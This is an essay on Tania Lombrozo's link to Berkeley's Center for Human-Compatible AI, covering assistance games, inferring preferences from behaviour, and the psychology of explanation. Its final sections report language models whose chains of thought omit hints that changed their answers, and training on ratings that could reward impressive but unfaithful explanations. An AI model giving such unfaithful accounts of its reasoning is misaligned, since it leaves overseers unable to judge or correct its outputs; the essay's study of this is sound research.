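# Tania Lombrozo and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

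## Why the Center for Human-Compatible AI wanted cognitive scientists

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It works on value alignment, which means making an AI system act on what people want, including what they did not spell out. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center in August 2016. Its faculty list includes Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies how people explain things. The Center wanted people who study the mind, even though a subject like hers looks remote from the mathematics of controlling machines, and it gave some of its reasons at the start.

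CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came out on August 29. Russell wanted to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems, meaning machines mathematically guaranteed to help people. The worry behind this aim, according to CHAI's website, is that machines more capable than humans will find solutions nobody can predict, some of which could do permanent harm.

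Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center. Russell had roughly $2.1 million from other funders, but most of it was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money. Seven investigators joined him. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were computer scientists at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern came from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja came from Michigan. The seventh, Tom Griffiths, a Berkeley professor of psychology and cognitive science, was the only cognitive scientist in the group.

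In its mission statement, CHAI reasons that the meaning of "beneficial" depends on properties of humans, so the work has to include social science. At the launch, the Center expected to add collaborators from economics, philosophy and other social sciences, and Russell remarked that people are far from perfect at putting their values into practice. Open Philanthropy listed "computational limitations and human inconsistency" among the possible research topics. The founders seem to have had in mind the psychology of choice, or how people's actions relate to what they want. None of these documents mentions the psychology of explanation.

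### Reading values off behavior

An engineer normally tells a learning machine what to do by writing a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The machine then searches for the behavior that scores highest, so a mistake in the rule can make it behave in ways the engineer didn't intend. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

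In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible. If a person makes coffee every morning, for example, coffee must be worth something to them at that hour. Used naively, the method produces a robot whose objective is to get coffee for itself. The designer can easily fix this by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A harder problem is that the method treats the person as an expert acting alone. Someone making coffee efficiently teaches an observer very little about where the spare beans are or what happens to a pot left on the hot plate.

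Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, three of whom were founding investigators of the Center, proposed a different set-up, now usually known as an assistance game. A person and a robot share a reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, but the robot has only a probability for each value θ might take. Both act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward, computed from the true θ. The robot revises its probabilities after each human action. Both get more reward once the robot has worked out θ, so nobody has to instruct the person to teach or the robot to learn.

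In the paper's toy example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that treats this as expert behavior learns only that a paperclip is worth more than 0.5. If it started by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, a robot that interprets the mixture as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. The gain depends on the robot interpreting the choice as the person meant it, which requires an account of how people behave when they know that someone is learning from them.

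Even where nobody is teaching, the robot needs a rule that connects wants to actions, and people do not always take the better option. The usual rule is noisily rational choice: people mostly pick the better option and make random errors, more often when the options are close in value. In symbols,

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a)),

where P(a) is the probability that someone picks option a, R(a) is what the option is worth to them, and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took the rule from psychology and econometrics, where R. Duncan Luce had published the general form in 1959.

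A person choosing between a tempting snack and a healthier one might take the tempting one 70% of the time. The rule sets the odds, 0.7 to 0.3, equal to exp(β × D), where D is how much more the tempting snack is worth to the person. With β = 1, D is the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The machine infers that the person prefers the tempting snack by that amount and stocks the cupboard accordingly.

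Now suppose that momentary temptation adds 1.5 to the less healthy snack's pull but nothing to what the person wants on reflection. The true difference is then 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. Without temptation, the person would pick the healthier snack about two times in three, so the machine has the preference backwards. Observing a thousand more choices at the same 70% would only narrow the machine's estimate around 0.85, without correcting the error.

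The choices determine the sum of worth and temptation, but not how much each contributes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018, showing that for any proposed reward function, some way of planning would produce exactly the observed actions. The machine therefore has to combine the data with an assumption about human error, and researchers at the Center disagreed about where to get that assumption.

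### Building the psychology in, or learning it

Fisac and colleagues, including Griffiths and Dragan, applied a model of teaching to assistance games, with some of their funding coming from the Center. Griffiths had published the model with Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman in 2014. In it, a teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner knows this. In the assistance game, the person still chooses noisily, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the robot's beliefs, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting the action.

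They tested it in a simulated kitchen, with no human participants. In the simplest case, the simulated person wants soup, the robot starts out believing the person wants salad, and the person waits for a turn. A robot that takes actions literally can't work out the recipe from this, but a robot with the teaching model infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. With four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time under the teaching model and 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. At β = 1, where the person makes many mistakes, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated person reasoned as the robot assumed, so the 97% shows how well the method works only when that assumption is true.

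The rival idea was to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested it on twelve simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One agent planned perfectly, five had a bias, and the other six were noisy versions of these. One of the biased agents had the snack problem. It set off for a large reward, but gave in to a small one on the way and stayed there. A neural network had to learn from 8,000 demonstrations how an agent planned, and then infer what the agent wanted. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred wants.

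| What the machine assumed or learned | Average score over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias, no known rewards | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias, some tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

Learning therefore worked better than a wrong assumption, but the neural network did not plan very well. When the researchers replaced it with an exact model, the score for watching the perfect agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues judged that the accuracy lost to the network's poor planning outweighed what learning had gained, and they recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and known facts about human bias. Their appendix suggests that this judgment is a little too strong, because a built-in model can fail almost completely when it is wrong about the agent. The same exact planner scored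 8.7% when it watched a noisy version of the perfect agent, and it averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, well below either learning method.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues, again including Griffiths, used data from real people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They started from the observation that a machine that plans for perfect play benefits from an opponent's blunders but is hurt by a partner's. They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and deliver soup. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cooperate with the imitation. They compared this agent with others that had learned by playing only with other programs.

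Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same in the other two, and the overall effect of agent type was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The imitation was crude, in that it sometimes got stuck repeating an action, modeled people poorly in two of the kitchens, and could not represent a player who adapts to a partner, as real players did. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledged that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the benefit without human data.

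The most direct comparison of psychological theory with raw data came from a public tournament to predict how people choose between lotteries, reported in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019). Entrants trained on 210 choice problems and predicted 60 new ones. Griffiths, Russell and three co-authors won with a machine-learning system whose inputs included both the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST and the separate mechanisms that make up that model. An entry based heavily on BEAST, with no machine learning, came second and was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th of 20.

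One theory-free entry is weak evidence against a whole approach, and 210 problems is little data for machine learning. BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting a choice. The more surprising finding is that, on choices with stated odds and no feedback, it predicted far better than prospect theory, the best-known account of how people depart from rational choice. The winners would therefore have gained less from a list of famous biases than from BEAST's assumptions.

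In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) concluded that real people are more complex than simple models allow, but that progress is still possible. By then the Center's publication list included more than thirty papers with Griffiths as an author. Under the heading "Social and human sciences: many humans, real humans", Russell planned more work with philosophers and social scientists on how a machine should act on behalf of many people at once. He also wanted to improve on the model of noisily rational choice, which, he wrote, ignores that people are more accurate when decisions are easy. The formula does make errors rarer as the gap in value between options widens, so he presumably meant that it leaves out other kinds of difficulty. It gives two decisions with the same gap the same error rate, even if one takes a glance and the other an hour of calculation.

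The same pages describe a problem that better prediction would not solve. The basic assistance game treats preferences as stable, and Russell warned that a machine built on this assumption might freely modify what people want. In the snack example, such a machine could serve the person by making them like the snack more.

### The dispute since then

Some researchers have tried to do without either remedy. In *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave agents a network design that processes the features of actions and observations together, so they could use natural links between the two, much as people hold up three fingers to mean three. The agents coordinated with people without any training on human data. This is a counterexample to the idea that cooperation always requires a model of human behavior, though the right convention in their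 task was one that people find obvious, and the result has no bearing on temptation.

The work at Berkeley has moved toward mixtures. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, with Russell and Dragan as co-authors) scaled the assistance game from fewer than 20 possible goals to more than 10^400. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. It cut the building actions of a simulated partner, trained to imitate people, from 200 to 158, while the finished share of the house rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human.

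Laidlaw and colleagues found that the best models of the human player for training such an assistant combined imitation with a search through possible moves. This is close to the middle ground of 2019, but the only theory built into these models is that people plan toward a goal. They include no theory of temptation or overconfidence, perhaps because neither comes up much when people build a block house. More specific theories are still useful for predicting how people choose between gambles. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes hybrids of psychology and machine learning as improving both accuracy and interpretability, and one of its methods first trains a model on 20,000 artificial choices labeled by BEAST.

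The case for building psychology in has also gained a proof. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a ceiling on what standard inverse methods can learn from a single action. In their example two blocks stand in a stack and two remain. The person wants either a squat shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or an L, with one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the squat shape must play to the side. Someone who wants the L can start with either move, so a literal robot expects them to play to the side half the time. If the robot begins with probability b on the squat shape and sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule gives

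b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 the result is one third, so the robot still guesses the L and puts the last block on top. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the squat shape has no move that prevents this, however rational the robot takes them to be. A robot with the teaching model avoids this mistake because it reasons that a person who wanted the L could have made that clear by playing on top, so a block at the side must mean the squat shape.

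Other researchers have objected that such a robot is more sensitive to a wrong assumption about whether the person is teaching at all. Lazarski and Fisac answer that, whether or not its model is accurate, the robot responds more readily to what people do and so leaves them more control. They support this with proofs and the block example, not with human participants, and the example also supports the objection. A person who wants the L may reasonably start at the side, but the robot that assumes teaching would then build the squat shape. The literal robot, starting from b = 0.2, would have built the L.

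## What the public record shows of Lombrozo's affiliation

Lombrozo did not write any of the work described so far, although she was at Berkeley for the Center's first two years. She joined the university's psychology department in 2006, after a doctorate at Harvard, and left for Princeton in 2018. She runs experiments on questions that philosophers also ask, such as what makes an explanation good, and she has held a second affiliation with the philosophy department at both Berkeley and Princeton. She was president of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology from 2019 to 2021.

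The Center's web page about its people and a 2020 progress report connect Lombrozo with the Center. She was not one of its founders, and neither the earlier launch announcement nor Open Philanthropy's earlier description of the grant mentions her.

### The entry on the people page

CHAI's *Our People* lists Lombrozo under "Faculty" as a professor of psychology at Berkeley who "will be joining" Princeton in July 2018, so the wording must be older than that month. It was probably written no earlier than 2017, the year in which her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) places her promotion from associate to full professor, because the Center's page distinguishes between ranks. It lists Anca Dragan as an associate professor and Emma Pierson, a computer scientist, as an assistant professor.

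She may have joined somewhat earlier, because the Center could have added the sentence about Princeton to an existing entry. Either way, she spent less than two years as a Berkeley member of the Center, and she had already arranged to leave Berkeley by the time the entry took its present form. Her move need not have mattered much, since four of the founding investigators worked at other universities.

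In September 2026 the page still described her move as something in the future, eight years after it happened. This doesn't show that the connection had been forgotten, because other parts of the page are also out of date. Pierson's entry, for example, still includes a request for prospective students to apply in fall 2024. The Center has updated Griffiths's entry to give his post at Princeton, and it has added two computer scientists, Pierson and Serina Chang. Joseph Halpern, one of the founders, is not listed under "Faculty". The Center kept Lombrozo on the list through these changes, perhaps because she still counted as a member and perhaps because nobody thought to ask.

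### A principal investigator

The progress report is stronger evidence. In it, Russell names "Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo (CHAI PIs)" among the Center's contacts at Princeton. A PI, or principal investigator, is usually the scientist who leads a research project or holds its grant. In the same line he calls the philosopher Lara Buchak a "CHAI Affiliate", and he counts the two groups separately, with 9 faculty investigators and 18 affiliate faculty. In the Center's own terms, Lombrozo was an investigator, so "faculty affiliate" describes her only loosely. She was still an investigator in September 2020, two years after leaving Berkeley.

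Russell, his seven founding colleagues and Lombrozo make nine. The total alone doesn't establish who the nine were, since it would be the same if a founder had left and someone else had joined. However, the people page supports this list. It has ten names under "Faculty", and removing Pierson and Chang, who seem to have arrived later, and restoring Halpern gives the same nine people.

In the next report, *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) repeats the figures of 9 and 18 in the same words. He also announces eight new affiliates but leaves the 18 unchanged, so he evidently carried the paragraph over from 2020.

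Lombrozo's title shows that the Center considered her an affiliate, but not what she did there. Russell names her in a passage about researchers elsewhere who might help to start more centers of this kind. He gives only names and titles for the Princeton researchers, including Lombrozo. He says more about the others he names: the two at Stanford had attended and spoken at the Center's workshops, and the four at Toronto had attended the 2020 workshop and were preparing a proposal for an institute costing $12 million to $24 million.

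The rest of the 2020 report does not mention her. It describes three graduate courses connected with the Center, from 2016, 2018 and 2020, and names their teachers, who came from computer science, philosophy and economics. It also names eleven speakers from the Center's technical seminar.

The long list of publications at the end is more informative, because it includes at least one paper by each of the other eight investigators and none by Lombrozo. The Center was not strict about relevance. The list includes Griffiths's work on the anchoring bias, a patent application for manipulating pictures of faces, and a preprint that Bart Selman co-wrote about detecting communities in networks. Lombrozo's CV has 28 journal articles dated 2017 to 2020. Several are about how people judge explanations and would have fitted at least as well, so it seems that nobody collected her papers for the list.

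The list includes a paper on curiosity by Griffiths and Rachit Dubey but, oddly, omits the 2019 conference paper on curiosity that they wrote with Lombrozo. Griffiths's authorship alone should have qualified it, and the Center listed other papers of his from that year's conference. The list was therefore incomplete even for the Center's most productive psychologist, so a missing paper or two is weak evidence. The absence of everything a principal investigator had published in four years is stronger evidence.

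### Where involvement could have gone unrecorded

As a psychologist, Lombrozo might not appear in a list of technical papers even if she was affiliated with the Center. According to Russell, the Center ran two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. If Lombrozo ever gave a talk there, it was more likely at the interdisciplinary seminar, but Russell names speakers only from the technical one.

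Lombrozo may also have attended the Center's annual workshops. They were small at first, with 30 participants in 2017 and 50 in 2018, and the organizers chose people recommended by earlier participants. An investigator on the same campus would have been an obvious guest. Russell gives the attendance figures but no names, and web searches turn up no participant list for either year.

Russell also helped to organize a workshop on AI safety or ethics at the Cognitive Science Society's 2017 conference. Lombrozo and her co-authors had three papers in the conference proceedings, so she could easily have attended. Her CV does not list a talk at the workshop, but that part of the CV is headed "Selected Conference Presentations", so she may have left some out.

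Her name is also missing from the later reports, though this means less than it might seem. She does not appear in the 2022 report's sections on talks, honors, new staff and affiliates. Russell does not name her in the 2023 report either, even though that year's workshop, with over 200 people, had sessions on explainability and on human cognition. But the same sections of the 2022 report and the whole 2023 report also omit Griffiths, a founding investigator, despite his papers on the 2020 list. By then the reports were mostly about Russell, the students and the affiliates.

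### Her own account of her career

Lombrozo lists no position, grant or talk connected with the Center in her 31-page CV from March 2024. She does list lesser affiliations, such as those with the two philosophy departments and Princeton's University Center for Human Values. She would presumably have listed the Berkeley center too if it had been an important part of her working life.

Her CV does not include everything, though. Edge's *Tania Lombrozo*, a short biography from her Berkeley years on a website for essays by scientists, lists her as a member of the university's Institute for Cognitive and Brain Sciences. The CV does not list that membership among her positions either, although she mentions speaking at the institute's faculty retreats. She may consider such memberships too minor to list.

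The missing grant is weaker evidence still, because she had little need of the Center's money. For several months from July 2017 she held three grants at once, two from the National Science Foundation and one from the James S. McDonnell Foundation, together worth about $1.73 million over their full terms. She could have worked with the Center's researchers without leaving a financial record of it. Of her later grants, "Autonomy and Moral Attribution" has the title closest to the Center's concerns. The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded that grant, worth $234,000, to her and the philosopher David Danks in 2020. Their joint papers in the CV are about how people think about one another's reasoning.

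The CV shows that she already knew some of the Center's people. She and Griffiths taught a graduate course on the foundations of cognition four times between 2008 and 2015. She, Griffiths and others also wrote a 2013 paper for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that compared computational models of explanation with people's judgments. She had written with Buchak about how people react when science explains where their beliefs come from. These connections could be why a psychologist of explanation joined a group of computer scientists. Most of them are older than the Center, so they can't show that it produced any work with her.

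### A collaboration or a listing

Lombrozo may have worked with the Center, as Griffiths did. In that case one would expect some joint papers that the Center counted as its own, a shared student, a workshop talk, or at least an up-to-date biography. Alternatively, the Center may have wanted psychologists among its faculty and Lombrozo may have been willing to be one, but little came of it. One would then expect the Center to include her name and title in its lists of people, but not to list any work by her.

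The second reading fits much better. Her move to Princeton is not a good defense of the first, because Griffiths also moved there and the Center continued to list his papers. The difference between her subject and the Center's is not a good defense either, because the Center listed his papers so freely.

Lombrozo may still have contributed informally. She could have advised a student, commented on a draft or attended the interdisciplinary seminar for a term, and a CV or an annual report would not normally mention any of this. The documents are evidence against a sustained research collaboration, which leaves traces, but they are almost no evidence against occasional advice.

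### Her engagement with AI outside the Center

Lombrozo's interest in AI is much easier to document than her part in the Center, and it came first. In 2015 she contributed an essay, "Don't be a chauvinist about thinking," to John Brockman's edited collection *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The essay's title suggests a warning against treating human thought as the only real kind. In 2019, for another of his collections, she asked how devices that connect people with other minds, human and machine, would change ideas about expertise.

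Lombrozo wrote a weekly column for *13.7: Cosmos & Culture*, a blog at the American broadcaster NPR, from October 2012 to April 2018, publishing more than 200 posts. The column ran for nearly all the time she could have spent at the Center before leaving Berkeley. Her CV does not list the posts' titles. If she ever explained to a general audience why she had joined a center for AI safety, or what she thought of its aims, she probably did so there.

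After the move, AI researchers began inviting her to speak about explanation. Two of the four such events in her CV were about explainable AI, research on getting AI systems to give people understandable reasons for their outputs. In July 2019 she gave a talk called "Explanatory virtues and vices" at a symposium on the subject in Montreal. She was due to give a keynote at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest meetings in the field. Her CV lists that talk among those canceled or postponed because of the pandemic, and she had not rescheduled it.

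In May 2022 Lombrozo also gave the keynote at an online workshop on human-centered explainable AI, part of the main conference on human-computer interaction. That July she taught a tutorial on the psychology of human explanation at a meeting of computational linguists, who work on language models.

These audiences wanted to hear about explanation, which she had studied since her doctorate. None of the titles is about inferring people's preferences from their behavior, which was the Center's main use for psychology in its early years. If the Center listed her in 2017 or 2018 because it expected explanation to matter for AI, it had that idea before any of these invitations, but it does not seem to have pursued it with her.

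Princeton has since made her responsible for part of its AI research, a more substantial role than any described in the Berkeley documents. According to PhilPeople's *Tania Lombrozo*, an entry in an online directory of philosophers, she co-directs Natural and Artificial Minds, a research initiative within the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. Her CV of March 2024 doesn't list the post, so she probably took it up later.

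## Whether research on explanation helps people judge what an AI tells them

The AI researchers who asked Lombrozo to speak about explanation had a practical use for the subject. Someone who has to approve a machine's diagnosis or plan usually can't redo the work behind it, so they depend on the reasons the machine gives. The hopeful view is that people can oversee a machine only if its reasons make sense to them, and that psychologists already know a good deal about which reasons make sense to people.

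Tim Miller, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this view in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of the social sciences for researchers in explainable AI. He complained that most of these researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He reported that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they prefer a few well-chosen causes to a complete list or a set of probabilities. He drew on Lombrozo's experiments, among others, and AI researchers usually learn of such work through his survey. The experiments were about diseases, animals and appliances, so their lessons for AI are inferences.

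### What explanations are for

Lombrozo takes a functional approach to explanation, studying what explanations let people predict and do, whereas philosophers have often tried to define explanation by its form, for example as a deduction from a law of nature. In 2006 she and the psychologist Susan Carey suggested that explanations identify relationships that people can apply to new cases. If someone asks why kangaroos have long tails, the answer "for balance" helps them guess which other animals will have long tails, while an answer about genes and growth is more useful to a vet treating a deformed kangaroo.

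On this account, people should like explanations that teach them something useful, and broadly they do. In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) reviewed evidence that people are more satisfied by explanations they perceive as supporting useful learning, but noted that these perceptions are imperfect. Someone overseeing an AI has to worry about this, because a reason can seem useful without being so.

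People also judge explanations by explanatory virtues, features such as simplicity and breadth that make an explanation seem good. A broad explanation covers many observations. Simplicity is harder to define. In *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), Lombrozo favored measuring it by the number of causes an explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. Insomnia and a poor appetite would account for these symptoms with two causes, both unexplained. Adding depression as the source of both makes three causes, but only one is unexplained. In experiments with similar choices, people chose the explanation with fewer unexplained causes more often than its probability warranted.

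### The pull of a single cause

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to act as doctors on an alien planet. A patient had two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. This could have been sound reasoning, since having one rare disease is usually more likely than having two.

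She therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Depending on the group, the single disease ranged from 15 times as likely as the pair to a tenth as likely. Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, but 67% still chose it when the pair was twice as likely, and 39% when the pair was ten times as likely.

Lombrozo compared these choices with Bayes' rule, which combines an initial belief with evidence. The students weighed the frequencies about as heavily as an ideal reasoner would, but they chose as if the single disease had started out about four times as likely as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In her 2016 review, she wrote that most people switched to the pair only when it was ten times as likely. The two figures are compatible because no group had a ratio between three and ten.

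For a worked example, suppose that a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 causes both of a patient's symptoms. Two other diseases, each affecting 1 person in 20, cause one symptom apiece. If they strike independently, the chance of having both is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400, so the pair is 2.5 times as likely as the single disease. With the fourfold head start, the odds on the single disease are

4 × (1/1,000) ÷ (1/400) = 1.6.

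About 62% of people would then choose the single disease, compared with 29% if their choices matched the true probabilities. They would split evenly only if the pair were four times as likely as the single disease, which would require each disease in the pair to affect about 1 person in 16. If the head start were only 2.3, the bottom of Lombrozo's interval, a slight majority would choose the pair.

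The calculation follows Lombrozo in treating the share of people who choose an explanation as if it were one reasoner's confidence in it. This standard is lenient, because a doctor who always chose the likelier explanation would pick the pair every time.

About half of the students justified their choice by saying it was more probable, and this share was about the same whatever the frequencies were. They do not seem to have thought they were trading accuracy for elegance. Most could do the arithmetic, since 69% solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities. Simplicity apparently affected what they thought was likely, which would make the bias hard for a person to notice.

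It also affected what they remembered. In a third experiment, 108 students watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease and later estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the pair estimated the single disease's frequency at 8% on average, while those who had chosen the single disease estimated it at 19%. If something similar happens when an AI gives the diagnosis, a person who accepts a simple but wrong one may later misremember the evidence against it.

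A fourth experiment points to a remedy. Lombrozo used a case where the pair of diseases was one and a half times as likely as the single one, and told students directly that about 73 aliens had the pair while 50 had the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the overlap themselves. Among students who were only asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46% chose it, not significantly fewer than 61%. This suggests that a diagnostic system should display the probability of each complete explanation, since a warning to think about likelihood might achieve little. Displaying the probabilities would help only if they were accurate.

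Designers also can't assume that people will always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that this preference was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, as in the alien cases. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement. Lombrozo's 2016 review describes a task made for children, with more transparent numbers, in which adults showed no preference for simplicity.

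Some AI researchers have adopted explanatory virtues for a different purpose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes them as standards for judging accounts of what happens inside a neural network. The virtues it uses come from the philosophy of science and are meant to identify better explanations. Lombrozo's results are about which explanations people like, and the disease example shows how far these can differ from the better ones.

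### The listener's task

If explanations are tools, their value should depend on the task they are used for. In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested this by giving everyone the same facts and varying their next task. In the first of three experiments, 412 people read about invented organisms and objects. One was the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface by day because light-seeking receptors control its motion. Rising helps it replenish its oxygen.

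Participants rated explanations of the behavior from 1 to 9. A mechanistic explanation cited the receptors, a functional one cited the need for oxygen, and a third cited the fact that the organism was a glenta. Participants knew they would soon have to predict whether a new specimen behaved the same way, using information about its causes, functions or category.

| What people would use to predict | Mechanistic explanation | Functional explanation |
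|---|---|---|
| Causes | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Functions | 6.64 | 7.49 |
| Category | 7.46 | 7.27 |

People rated an explanation higher when it suited their task, although the bottom row suggests this was more because a bad fit lowered ratings than because a good fit raised them. People predicting from categories rated the mechanistic explanation as highly as people predicting from causes did. A comparison group that made no predictions should have shown which effect was responsible, but its ratings were inconsistent across the experiments.

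The second experiment, with 496 people acting as museum assistants, gave similar results for mechanistic and functional explanations. Its evidence is somewhat weaker because another 317 people were excluded for failing a memory check. In the third experiment, some of the 246 participants learned from feedback in a guessing game whether causes or functions were the better clue. Learning that causes were useful raised ratings of mechanistic explanations, but learning that functions were useful did not raise ratings of functional ones. Drawing attention to a feature without making it useful had no effect, though the difference between usefulness and attention alone was only marginally significant.

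Vasilyeva and colleagues called the effects "small but reliable" and found that people's general preferences stayed fairly stable across tasks. This suggests that a hospital engineer looking for the cause of a fault and a doctor deciding on a treatment might want different explanations of the same AI output. But participants only rated how good the explanations were, and the researchers did not measure whether the preferred ones led to better predictions. In the second experiment, the task also had no significant effect on how probable people thought an explanation was. Fitting explanations to listeners might therefore make people like them more without helping people spot false ones.

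### Satisfying explanations that are empty or unfaithful

The 2017 participants gave circular explanations, such as that the glenta rises because some things can rise, an average rating of about 2 out of 9. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants and found that a little technical language makes people worse at rejecting circular explanations.

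In one circular explanation, burning scented candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. Another version added that the change was to "base excision repair", a term few laypeople know. In the first experiment, adding such jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, although people found the explanation no easier to understand. When the explanation already described the steps from cause to effect, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying.

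Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Readers reported fewer gaps when an explanation contained jargon, even jargon the researchers had invented, such as "dryholysis". Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did so for complete explanations too, so perceived expertise can't account for the pattern. The assumption has some basis, since a technical term often does stand for something an expert could explain. In several experiments, jargon also made people more inclined to consult an expert, which is a sensible response.

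Lombrozo and Cruz suggest that language models may learn from their training data which cues people respond to, and so use jargon by default. They call this an alignment problem, because people may want to understand something while the model gives them an explanation that is merely engaging. Their claim about language models is a prediction, since their participants did not evaluate explanations from one.

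Research on explanation also gives some reason to doubt that people can judge an AI's explanations well. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer simple causes and impressive terms, training can reward a model for supplying them whether or not they are accurate, even if nobody intends to deceive. *Machine understanding* (2026), which Lombrozo co-wrote with Chen, Grimm and colleagues, cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper applies the law to tests of what AI systems understand. Applying it to ratings of explanations goes beyond the paper, but the reasoning is the same. The paper also notes that people's sense of understanding is not a reliable guide to whether they understand.

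An AI's explanation is also hard to judge because it can be about the world or about the AI. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the output. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements, while the other calculates it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the first program printed the formula beside each answer, the explanation would be simple, broad and physically correct, but unfaithful, because the program doesn't use the formula. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the program to work for any time, but it fails for every time missing from its table. By Lombrozo's functional standard, the explanation helps people predict how objects fall but misleads them about the program.

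Real models give unfaithful explanations as well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date, but readers still face the problem that an explanation may contain no sign of what it leaves out.

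### When the AI is wrong

Both sides can accept all of these findings, but they disagree about whether explanations make people more accurate when the AI is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree will help them when the AI is right and harm them when it is wrong, which is when oversight matters most.

One of the most direct tests is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sunnie Kim, Lombrozo and three colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model's responses. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect responses. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had similarly found that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations from earlier AI systems, whether or not they were right.

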